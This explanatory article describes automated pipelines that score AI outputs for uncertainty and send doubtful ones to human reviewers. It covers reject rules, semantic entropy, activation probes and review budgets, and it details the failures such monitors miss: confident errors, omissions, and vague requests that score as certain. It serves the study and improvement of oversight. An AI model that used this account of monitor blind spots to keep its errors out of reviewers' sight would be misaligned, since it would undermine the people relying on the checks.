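# Automated flagging of ambiguous AI outputs for human review, and the failures it misses

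## How a flagging pipeline divides outputs between machines and people

A flagging pipeline checks the outputs of a generative AI system when there are too many for people to read. A second program, the detector, scores each reply, summary or moderation decision for how doubtful it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the output for another look. The operator releases everything else unread. Some operators hold flagged outputs back until someone has checked them, while others release them and check afterwards.

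A flagging pipeline checks outputs in tiers, each of which costs more than the one before. The first tier is a detector, the next may be a stronger model, and the last is a person. Passing a flagged output to the next tier is called escalating it. The detectors discussed most in this field are ambiguity detectors, which look for signs of doubt such as low probability, disagreement between repeated answers, or hedged wording.

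Flagging pipelines are built to handle large volumes of outputs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes online content moderation, where, by its account, the choice between trusting a language model's judgement and sending the case to a human reviewer comes up billions of times a day. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the example of someone who needs verdicts on a million pairs of model-written texts.

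### Two replies to patients

Some health systems now use a language model to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built an automated error checker for such drafts at Stanford Health Care. In the first stage, a language model reads the patient's message, the draft and some of the patient's record, and decides whether the draft contains any error. If it finds one, a second stage assigns the error to one or more of 59 codes. The better of the two versions they tried also receives up to five similar past exchanges, showing how clinicians there had answered before. That version flagged 307 of 1,570 drafts, about a fifth.

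Suppose a hospital used a checker like this to decide which drafts a person reads. Here are two invented messages, based on types of error from the Stanford list.

A woman who takes a blood thinner asks whether to stop it before a tooth extraction. An AI model drafts a reply with advice to keep taking it in the first paragraph and to skip two days in the last. The detector flags the draft because these instructions conflict. A stronger model reads the draft alongside her chart, can't determine which instruction applies, and escalates it to a nurse, who checks with the prescribing doctor and rewrites the reply.

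A man four days out from knee surgery mentions that one calf is sore and swollen, and asks whether he can add ibuprofen to his other painkillers. The draft answers the ibuprofen question clearly and kindly but doesn't mention the calf symptoms, which could mean a blood clot and need prompt attention. The wording isn't hesitant or contradictory, so the score stays under the threshold and the reply goes out. The Stanford list has a code for this error, "missed escalation of care", but that helps only if the detector applies it. The hospital will probably learn of the mistake only if the man gets worse or writes again.

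Releasing such replies unread is mostly hypothetical for now, because the drafting tools assume that a clinician reads each draft. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) rated drafts for 51 messages to cancer clinics and concluded that humans must still review them before they are sent. Elsewhere in medicine, however, the human step is being challenged. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported a dispute among doctors over a prescription refill programme in Utah, which had raised the question of whether AI can take on tasks that previously only doctors could perform.

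The Stanford results give some reason for caution. A physician read 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, while the better checker flagged 36. Even if every one of those 36 flags was right, at least 21 faulty drafts carried no flag. (The team drew half of the hundred from drafts in which an automated check had found an error, so 57% is not an estimate for all drafts.)

### The four outcomes, with numbers

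An output is either a failure or acceptable, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Most terms in this subject refer to ratios between the numbers of outputs in these four groups.

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 2,000 are failures. Of these, 1,600 are of known kinds, which somebody had defined and labelled when the team built the detector. The other 400 are of unforeseen kinds, which are easy to underestimate. Physicians and researchers at Stanford began with 37 error codes they had devised themselves. After a language model went through 1,000 real exchanges and a physician revised the results, the list had 59 codes.

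The detector flags 90% of failures of known kinds. It flags 10% of good outputs and 10% of failures of unforeseen kinds, because its score does not distinguish between the two. Every flagged output goes to a person without a stronger model checking it first. We assume for now that reviewers recognise every failure that reaches them.

| | Failures | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and read by a person | 1,480 caught (1,440 known, 40 unforeseen) | 9,800 false alarms | 11,280 |
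| Not flagged, and released unread | 520 misses (160 known, 360 unforeseen) | 88,200 | 88,720 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A miss is a failed output that the detector did not flag. The other measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | share of outputs escalated to people | 11,280 of 100,000, or 11.3% |
| Acceptance rate | share of outputs released without human review | 88,720 of 100,000, or 88.7% |
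| Recall | share of all failures that the detector flags | 1,480 of 2,000, or 74% |
| Residual failure rate | share of unflagged outputs that are failures | 520 of 88,720, or 0.59% |

The pipeline cuts human reading by about 89% and still sends roughly three in four failures to a reviewer. About 1 in 170 unread outputs is a failure, compared with 1 in 50 if nobody checked anything. Only about 13% of flagged outputs are failures, so reviewers spend most of their time on good ones.

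The team running this pipeline would probably report a recall of 90% rather than the actual 74%, because they would measure it on labeled failures of the kinds they already know about. They would then expect 160 misses a day, when the real number is 520. More work on the known kinds would not close the gap, because even catching every one of them would raise recall to only 82%.

The example uses a 2% failure rate for convenience. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting clinically consequential errors in a third to a half of model outputs. At rates like that, it would be hard to defend releasing any output unread just because a detector with 74% recall didn't flag it.

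### Where a missed error goes by the name "false positive"

Readers comparing research papers with the tables above should check what each paper counts as a positive. In the tables, a positive is a flag, so a false positive is a good output that the detector flagged and a false negative is a bad output that it missed. Bachar and colleagues instead count a decision to trust the model as positive. Their "false positive" is therefore a wrong output that the system trusted, and their "false negative" is a correct output sent to a reviewer unnecessarily.

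Both conventions are valid, but they give very different figures for the same pipeline. With "trust" as the positive class, the example has a recall of 90% (it trusts 88,200 of 98,000 good outputs) and a precision of 99.4% (88,200 of the 88,720 outputs it trusts are good). With "failure" as the positive class, recall is 74% and precision is 13%. A reader who mistook the first pair of figures for the second would think that the detector finds nine failures in ten and almost never raises a false alarm.

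"Coverage" is also ambiguous. In papers on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of cases the model answers, so it corresponds to the acceptance rate. Jung and colleagues use the word this way. Detector coverage is the share of all failures, by frequency, that belong to kinds the detector flags more often than it flags good outputs. In the example, the acceptance rate is 88.7% and detector coverage is 80%.

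### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea is much older than language models. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted two papers by the engineer C. K. Chow that later work treats as a starting point. Chow's 1957 paper was about machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Chow let the machine either identify a character or reject it "if the data are ambiguous". The penalty was lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and usually much higher for a misreading, because undetected errors were the most serious worry in designing such a machine. The best machine picks the decision with the lowest expected penalty.

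Chow's 1970 paper put the rule in the form that people still use. Take the probability of the most likely character, given what the machine has read. Accept that character if the probability is at least 1 − t, and reject otherwise. The threshold t comes from the costs:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If a correct reading costs nothing and an error costs fifty times as much as a manual check, the rejection threshold t is 0.02, and the machine should hand over any character it has more than a 2% chance of misreading. Rejected patterns went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", which was already a simple tiered system. Chow called the probability that the machine does not reject a pattern the "acceptance rate".

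An example from the paper shows how rejecting ambiguous patterns prevents errors but adds human work. Two classes are equally common, with measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the first and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. Three-eighths of all patterns fall in that range, where the machine's best guess is wrong one time in three. If the machine always guesses, its error rate is one-eighth. It can avoid all errors by rejecting every pattern in the range, but it then sends three-eighths of its work to people, and it would have classified two-thirds of those patterns correctly.

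Chow proved something stronger as well. Lower the threshold slightly from t and the newly rejected patterns are ones that the machine would have got wrong with probability about t, so the error rate falls by t times the increase in the reject rate. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate E from the reject rate R:

E(t) = −∫ s dR(s), with s running from 0 to t

An operator could thus calculate the error rate from the rejections alone, without anyone finding the errors. This would be useful for a modern pipeline too, but it requires the true probabilities. Chow acknowledged that designers seldom know these completely, and suggested testing the assumptions by comparing the measured trade-off between errors and rejections with the calculated one. When the probabilities are inaccurate, as with the reply about the ibuprofen, the rule can accept a wrong output because its computed probability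 of error is tiny, and the calculation then counts almost no error.

Later researchers generalised the rule from characters to any prediction. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the now standard description of a selective model as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to accept the prediction. Its performance is shown as a curve that plots the error among accepted predictions against the share accepted. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied this to deep networks. Its method starts from a trained classifier and a target error rate, and looks for a selection function that accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the error among them below the target, with a stated level of confidence.

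*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates two reasons to reject. Ambiguity rejection is for regions of cases where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because the classes overlap. Novelty rejection is for inputs that look too unlike the training data. Novelty rejection may sometimes catch unforeseen kinds of failure, but it tests whether the input is unusual, and the message from the man with the swollen calf was ordinary.

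The rules so far depend only on the machine's uncertainty and give every human review the same fixed penalty. In research on learning to defer to an expert, the decision also depends on the person's abilities, so a case goes to a human when the human is likely to do better on it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists work that chooses among several experts and work that trains models to complement the experts' abilities. Accounting for reviewers' abilities would make no difference in the running example, because its reviewers never err.

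Recent designs for language models apply the older rule at several tiers. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small model answers if its confidence is above one threshold and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. A separate uncertainty threshold determines when the question goes to a human expert. The system is designed to limit the chance of an error that no human sees, computing costs and the share of questions that reach the expert. Jung and colleagues built a similar cascade of three language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. In a test on chatbot conversations, it judged 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those judgments.

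## What ambiguity detectors measure, and the errors they score as certain

Chow's character reader and the cascades of language models both depend on a number that represents the machine's uncertainty. A language model provides several such numbers, based on how it spreads probability over possible answers or on what it writes when asked how sure it is. These numbers describe the model's uncertainty, but they don't measure whether the output is bad.

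### Ambiguity, uncertainty, error and novelty

A request is ambiguous when it leaves out something the right answer depends on. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for pain, without mentioning their age, health or symptoms. A model is uncertain when it divides its probability among answers that mean different things. An output is wrong when it is false or unacceptable, no matter how probable the model made it. An input is unusual when it is the kind novelty rejection is meant to catch.

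Any one of these can occur without the other three.

| Case | Ambiguous request | Uncertain model | Wrong output | Unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for pain. The model says yes every time, and this person can safely take it. | yes | no | no | no |
| Someone asks when the town's hospital opened. The model splits its probability between 1911 and 1912 and prints the right year. | no | yes | no | no |
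| A quiz question asks for the national animal of Greenland. The model answers "Arctic fox" with high probability. | no | no | yes | no |
| A patient asks in Morse code when the clinic opens. The model gives the right hours with high probability. | no | no | no | yes |

The Greenland error is real, but its high probability is an assumption. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports the error from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The same model gave the expected answer, polar bear, when the question came with a different prompt.

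An uncertainty detector would flag the correct opening date for the hospital and release the wrong answer about Greenland. It would also release the ibuprofen reply, which does no harm to the person who asked. But someone with kidney disease could send the same words and get the same reply with the same score. The Morse message falls under novelty rejection.

### How detectors compute the main signals

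A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the tokens in a three-token answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36, and the usual uncertainty score is the negative natural logarithm of that, 1.02. Long answers score as more uncertain simply because their product includes more probabilities, so many detectors divide the score by the number of tokens, giving 0.34 in this example.

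Token probability reflects only the token the model chose, while entropy also depends on the alternatives. At each position, entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all possible tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty alternatives split the other 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65, although the chosen token's probability is the same. The mean token entropy of an answer is the average over all its positions.

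Both scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them, so each looks less certain than the answer they share. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, addresses this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second, smaller language model can check.

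Suppose a detector asks a model for the capital of Australia five times:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.15 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.05 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 0.20 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | Melbourne |

The three groups have total probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the samples. In the form that Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use, the score weights the logarithm of each group's probability by its share of the samples:

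−(0.6 ln 0.50 + 0.2 ln 0.20 + 0.2 ln 0.10) ≈ 1.20

If the provider hides the model's probabilities, a detector can use each group's share of the answers instead, which gives 0.95. With this method, five answers with one meaning would score 0, and five different cities would score 1.61, the maximum. *HACK* takes a plain average over the groups, which gives 1.54 for the five answers that scored 0.95. A detector therefore can't simply reuse a threshold that works with another team's version of semantic entropy.

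Simpler methods use the same samples to count the groups or measure how often the samples disagree with the main answer. Hybrid methods combine samples with probabilities. For example, CoCoA multiplies a token-based score by the average disagreement between the main answer and the samples, and semantic density estimates how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the main answer.

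Stated confidence requires no extra samples or token probabilities. The detector gives the model the question and the answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. A cruder version searches the output for hedges such as "I'm not sure".

The remaining signal is disagreement between models, where a detector puts the question to a second model and flags the output if the two answers differ. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and *HACK* provides some evidence that they do. Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models could both answer under a plain prompt, and compared the ones each got wrong when the prompt changed. The overlap was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 means identical sets of errors. If each model got 100 such questions wrong, they would share only about 17 to 28 of them, so a second model would contradict most of the first one's errors.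 The comparison leaves out questions that either model lacked the knowledge to answer, and two models that had learned the same falsehood would agree on it.

Measuring agreement among samples can also miss omissions that the samples share. Five drafts of a reply to the man with the swollen calf might all give the same answer to his ibuprofen question and leave out the calf. They would agree perfectly, so the semantic entropy would be zero.

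### The matched-question experiment

Goloburda and colleagues tested whether these signals behave differently depending on the source of the uncertainty. They wrote three versions of each question because existing sets of clear and ambiguous questions also differ in topic and answer length, which could explain any difference in the signals.

The original questions each have a list of correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question into three versions, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected every result. The single-answer version adds enough detail that only one answer fits. The several-answer version asks for any one item from the list, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The vague version removes something essential from the single-answer version. In one example from the instructions to GPT-5, the single-answer version asks for an officially recognised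 Indian language spoken mainly in the Jammu region (Dogri). The vague version says only "that region", so nobody can answer it without asking which region is meant.

Vague questions were hard to write. GPT-5 tended to remove so much that only "Who said that?" remained, or too little to make the question unclear. The students edited 218 of the 592 vague questions, compared with 67 of the single-answer ones and 48 of the several-answer ones. The team then dropped every triplet that contained a rejected question, which left 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

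Five models answered the questions: four open ones with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team scored the answers with 16 uncertainty methods, based on token probability, agreement among samples, both, or stated confidence. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on at least 98% of a sample of each type. For vague questions, asking for clarification counted as correct, and a definite answer counted as a failure even if it was right.

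The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio. It is computed by discarding answers in order of uncertainty, most uncertain first, and tracking the quality of the answers that remain. The area under that curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for an ideal order that discards all the failures first:

ratio = (area for the method − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

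A ratio of 0 means the method is no better than chance, and a ratio of 1 means it ranks every failure ahead of every good answer. The team stopped discarding at 75% because no practical system would reject everything.

The table gives the average ratio over the five models for six of the methods. The third column of figures is for a mix of single-answer and vague questions, because a method has to tell the two apart.

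| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and vague | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
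| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse in all three harder settings. The average ratio fell by 0.13 to 0.35 on questions with several valid answers, by 0.11 to 0.22 when vague questions were mixed in, and by 0.14 to 0.29 with all three types together. Semantic density ranked first on single-answer questions but tenth on the full mixture, where sequence probability, which needs no extra samples, came within about 0.01 of the best method. An operator who chose a detector using a benchmark of clear questions could easily end up generating extra samples that add little on real traffic.

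Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GPT-4.1, stated confidence scored 0.855 for single-answer questions, far above anything else, but only 0.295 to 0.320 in the other settings. On the largest open model, it fell from 0.764 to 0.076, close to chance, when questions had several valid answers. The drop was less consistent on two of the smaller models, where 4 and 7 of the 16 methods scored slightly higher on several-answer questions than on single-answer ones. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, which keeps its scores steady.

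The team ran a smaller test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not expose token probabilities for these models, so the team could test only five methods. All five again did best on single-answer questions. On GPT-5.6, the score for counting meaning groups fell from 0.340 on single-answer questions to −0.029 on questions with several valid answers, slightly worse than discarding answers at random. Stated confidence scored highest on the full mixture of questions, at 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.385 and 0.277 for the best sampling method.

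### Why good answers can look doubtful and vague questions look safe

Several valid answers and a vague question both lower a detector's score on this test, but they push the measured uncertainty in opposite directions.

If a question has N equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of about 1/N, and so an uncertainty of about ln N. For example, if a question asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model divides its probability evenly among ten correct animals, whichever it names will have an uncertainty of 2.30. Sampling has the same flaw, because five samples that name five different animals give the maximum semantic entropy, as could samples from a model that has not learned the answer. The detector then flags a good output, and a reviewer checks it unnecessarily. The same problem probably affects any task with many acceptable outputs,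 such as drafting a letter, though the experiment covered only short factual questions in English.

An ambiguity detector can overlook ambiguity in the request, because the model usually picks one reading of a vague question and answers that. Its samples then agree with each other and its token probabilities are high. A detector set to catch wrong answers to clear questions would miss many answers to vague ones, which scored as less uncertain. The ibuprofen question is probably one such case. If all five sampled replies say yes and refer to the dose on the packet, the semantic entropy is zero, even though the facts about the patient are still missing.

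The models in the experiment hardly ever asked for clarification. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 never did so in 539 attempts, and the highest rate was 3.5%. This is partly because the prompt told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence with no extra text. A deployed assistant told to ask when something is unclear would presumably ask more often.

Liu and colleagues treat the ambiguity of a question as the entropy of its possible answers. This seems to predict the opposite result, since a vague question should produce more varied answers and a higher score. But their theory covers all the answers that could be right given what the person wrote, while a detector measures only the answers the model produces, which can cluster around one reading.

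Their own method avoids the problem by examining the request before the model writes anything. They took clear medical exam questions and had GPT-4o write a vague version of each by omitting details, using broader terms or adding a mild contradiction. They fed both versions to a model and recorded its activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) at the last token of the prompt. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two versions apart from those activations. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system asks the user for more information. Across four open models, this raised answer accuracy by an average of 9.48% over the baselines. However, because GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's way of being vague, which may not match how patients write.

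### Errors made with high certainty

A confident error is a wrong output that shows none of the signs of doubt the detector measures. Whether an error counts as confident depends on the detector, since an answer can have a high token probability and still change when the model answers again. Confident errors are easy to explain if the model learned something false in training. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a stranger case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can answer correctly.

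The researchers used two large question sets, TriviaQA for trivia and Natural Questions for search queries. They collected six answers to each question, one by choosing the most probable token at every step and five with some randomness. A model counted as knowing the answer only if all six matched the reference. The researchers then asked the question again after an introduction that changed the setting. One introduction came from a child who wanted help with a school project. Another described two students in an exam, contained deliberate spelling mistakes, and asked the model to continue as the weaker student. If a model had known the answer but now got it wrong, the researchers classed the mistake as an error despite knowledge.

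In the last step, the team measured how certain those errors were, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that minimized the total number of certain errors and uncertain correct answers. They calculated it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the threshold stricter, so fewer errors count as certain. They also removed answers that resembled a synonym or near-match of the right answer, which eliminated 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

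Between 10% and 40% of the remaining errors were above the certainty threshold. The problem was no smaller in a 27-billion-parameter model than in the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it was worse in models with extra training to follow instructions. About a fifth of the errors made by the base version of Mistral-7B had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9.

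*HACK*, by an overlapping team, answers much of the objection that the introductions were odd, especially the one that asked the model to play a weak student. Simhi and colleagues wrote 56 more realistic prompts, including ordinary requests for help and standard instructions to be accurate and concise, and human raters judged them neutral. With ten of these prompts, the three raw models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 10.6% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Even prompts that only demanded accuracy caused such errors, including the Greenland one.

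Between 9% and 43% of these errors were scored as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the share was 39.6% by token probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy, so sampling several answers exposed about half of the errors that looked certain from a single answer. For the instruction-tuned version, the shares were 28.7% and 31.2%, so sampling gave no such advantage.

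The range of 9% to 43% is a share of the errors on questions the model knew, and most answers to such questions were right. Multiplying the two ranges' low ends together, and then their high ends, suggests that confident errors made up very roughly 0.3% to 5% of answers to known questions. Even these small percentages matter, because the residual failure rate in the running example was only 0.59%. This estimate excludes confident errors on questions the model could not answer at all.

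Certain errors do not seem to be only the random mistakes that any imperfect score makes. If they were, different prompts should produce different ones. Simhi and colleagues measured how much the certain errors from pairs of prompts overlapped, and compared this with the overlap between random selections of errors of the same size. For the raw Llama model on Natural Questions, the certain errors overlapped by 25.7% and the random selections by 5.1%. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a new prompt is less likely to change an answer that the model gives with high probability. This persistence is still a problem for a flagging pipeline, because changing the prompt can leave some of the same errors unflagged.

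### Why moving the threshold does not fix this

An operator can demand more certainty before releasing an answer, but this also sends more correct answers to reviewers, as in Chow's two-class example.

Suppose a model gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers, and the certainty scores overlap in the way these studies describe:

| Certainty needed for release | Errors flagged | Errors released | Right answers flagged |
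|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 8 | 450 |

The stricter threshold catches 12 more errors, but reviewers have to read 282 more outputs to find them. The detector scores the remaining 8 errors as more certain than half of the right answers. If the operator kept tightening the threshold, the pipeline would send most outputs to reviewers.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on a small instruction-tuned Llama model. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. An entropy threshold that kept 97% of the right answers removed only about 5% of these errors. Four other fixes, such as taking a vote among ten sampled answers or asking the model to check itself, each removed less than 10%.

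The same paper traces many confident errors to post-training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It compares five open models before and after this stage on about 22,000 factual questions. Most of its comparisons show at least ten times as many confident errors afterwards, although its tables give conflicting counts for some models. It attributes the increase to a common training objective that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps rewarding a wider gap between their probabilities. On questions where the model has no relevant knowledge, this can push an arbitrary answer close to certainty.

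Asking the model again did not expose most of these errors, because it usually repeated the same wrong name. On instruction-tuned models, semantic entropy was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although this result appears to cover only answers with high token probability.

Uncertainty is still a useful signal for outputs in general. In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, right answers were more certain than wrong ones at every threshold. Of the errors on known questions, 9% to 43% were certain, so a detector could have flagged the other 57% to 91%. In the matched-question experiment, every method's average ratio was well above zero even on the full mixture of questions. On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 92% of the time. A detector that good would save a great deal of review, and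 most of the errors it let through would be ones to which the model had assigned high confidence.

### Errors that survive rewording, and signals from inside the model

The errors in *HACK* depend on the prompt by design. The model answered correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, so a detector that reworded the question might catch these errors. But *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can stay close to the same internal state when the prompt changes slightly and repeat the same confident mistake.

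Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted two open models' factual errors into three kinds. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness. If any variation produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, but at least one led the model to admit doubt, they called it expressed uncertainty. They called the remaining errors confabulations.

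When the models had to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions allowed them to write "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Much of the confidence in the first test evidently came from requiring an answer.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of cases of expressed uncertainty. Results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for confabulations, so the choice of detector matters a lot. Few confabulations remained, however. Applying these averages to 100 wrong answers gives about 35 misses, made up of 23 semantic illusions, 10 cases of expressed uncertainty and 2 confabulations. On these figures, an operator would gain more by catching errors that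 a paraphrase can expose than by pursuing the most persistent ones.

Detectors that read uncertainty from the model's internal activations were best at catching confabulations, and they caught them more often than semantic illusions. Looking for stated doubt worked worst, because confabulated answers contain none.

*HACK* found a similar pattern. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of models that were either answering correctly or making errors despite having the relevant knowledge. The system could withhold an answer when the probe indicated an error. The probes handled more of the confident errors than methods based on certainty or special prompts, and they improved slightly more when confident errors made up 65% of the training examples. A probe trained on errors from one style of prompt lost less than five percentage points on the others, which suggests that it had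 learned something more general than the prompt's wording.

Some internal signals do not help. Huang and colleagues followed the leading token through a model's layers and found that confident wrong answers developed in nearly the same way as confident right ones. In both cases, the token gained its lead over the others only in the last layers. However, they tracked only a few simple quantities, while a probe can use thousands of activations at once. Many of their questions were also about obscure facts that the model may never have learned.

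A probe needs labelled errors from the model it will monitor, because models differ in what they have learned and where they fail. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't give. A company that rents such a model may have only repeated samples, stated confidence and a second model's answer to use as signals.

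## How much human review flagging saves

Signals such as stated confidence and semantic entropy rank outputs by how doubtful they look, but how many of them people should read depends on the cost of a review and the harm an uncaught error would do.

### The cost-based threshold

Suppose an output has probability p of being wrong. If the operator releases it unread, the expected loss is p times the cost of a missed error. If a person reads it first, the operator pays for the review and loses nothing more, provided the reviewer catches any error. A review is therefore worth paying for when

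p × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

Dividing both sides by the cost of a missed error gives the threshold:

p > cost of a review / cost of a missed error

This is Chow's rule for the case where a correct reading incurs no loss. If reviewers miss some errors, each review is less valuable, so the threshold rises.

Applying the rule requires knowing only whether each output's probability of being right is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a machine that should answer whenever it has more than an 80% chance of being right. It makes no difference whether the chance is 88% or 96%.

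The running example had 100,000 outputs a day, of which 2,000 were failures. Suppose the detector's scores sort them into four groups:

| Failure rate in the group | Outputs | Failures | Reviews per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 |
| 7.3% | 9,280 | 680 | 14 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.47% | 68,720 | 320 | 215 |

The top two groups together are the 11,280 outputs that the detector flagged before. If avoiding one missed error is worth 10 reviews, the operator should read only the top group, which gives a review rate of 2% and a recall of 40%. If it is worth 20 reviews, the operator should read the top two groups, for a review rate of 11.3% and a recall of 74%. At 150 reviews, the third group becomes worth reading too, which raises the review rate to 31.3% and the recall to 84%. Above about 215 reviews, people should read every output, so the detector saves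 no review work.

An average across groups can hide a group that isn't worth reviewing. If catching a failure is worth 50 reviews, the third group isn't worth reading, because it takes 100 reviews per failure caught. Yet the average for the top three groups combined is about 19 reviews per failure, well under the limit of 50.

A better generative model doesn't necessarily need many fewer reviewers, because most flags are false alarms:

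review rate = failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × false alarm rate

In the example, the share of outputs flagged is 0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.3%. Halving the failure rate while keeping the same detector and threshold would lower it only to 10.6%. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports that its first stage forwarded 53% of cloth images to the second, and that 85% of those were false alarms. By the same formula, the first stage would still forward 50% of images if the share with defects fell from 8% to 1%.

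### What changes when the number of reviewers is fixed

A team with a fixed staff can't choose its threshold freely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time each takes, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. At three minutes each, the 11,280 flagged outputs would take 564 hours a day. A team with 250 hours a day could give 5,000 of them the full three minutes or spend about 80 seconds on each, and either way it would catch fewer errors.

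With 5,000 reviews available, the team should read the outputs with the highest scores. In the example, these are all 2,000 from the top group and 3,000 from the second, which together contain about 1,020 failures. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that only the order of the scores matters for this choice, so a detector whose probabilities are all too low will pick the same outputs as an accurate one if both rank the outputs the same way. The operator still needs accurate probabilities to judge whether the team is the right size. If a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews, each unread output in the second group has an expected cost of about 1.5 reviews. Reading it would cost only one, so hiring more reviewers would save money.

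Ranking by probability also treats all errors as equally harmful. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking by a broader measure:

value of a review = probability of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of the review

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Reviewers could read 20% of the answers, or 144, so even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers unread. Ranking by risk alone came within about two answers of that limit. The broader measure changed which wrong answers reached reviewers. The benchmark's rules could automatically correct about 102 of these from the evidence, compared with 43 under the risk ranking.

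This improvement matters less if reviewers can withhold a bad answer, since they see almost the same number of bad answers under both rankings. Under the new ranking, reviewers also read none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, and the unread errors were more severe overall. An operator should probably include severity in the ranking but be wary of favouring errors just because they are easy to fix.

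Reviewers with a fixed budget often miss confident errors because these sit near the bottom of the queue. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this on financial questions. When reviewers could read 20% of answers, rankings based on the model's outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors. Reading a random 20% would catch about 20%, so the rankings were sometimes worse than random selection for these errors. Probes of the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%.

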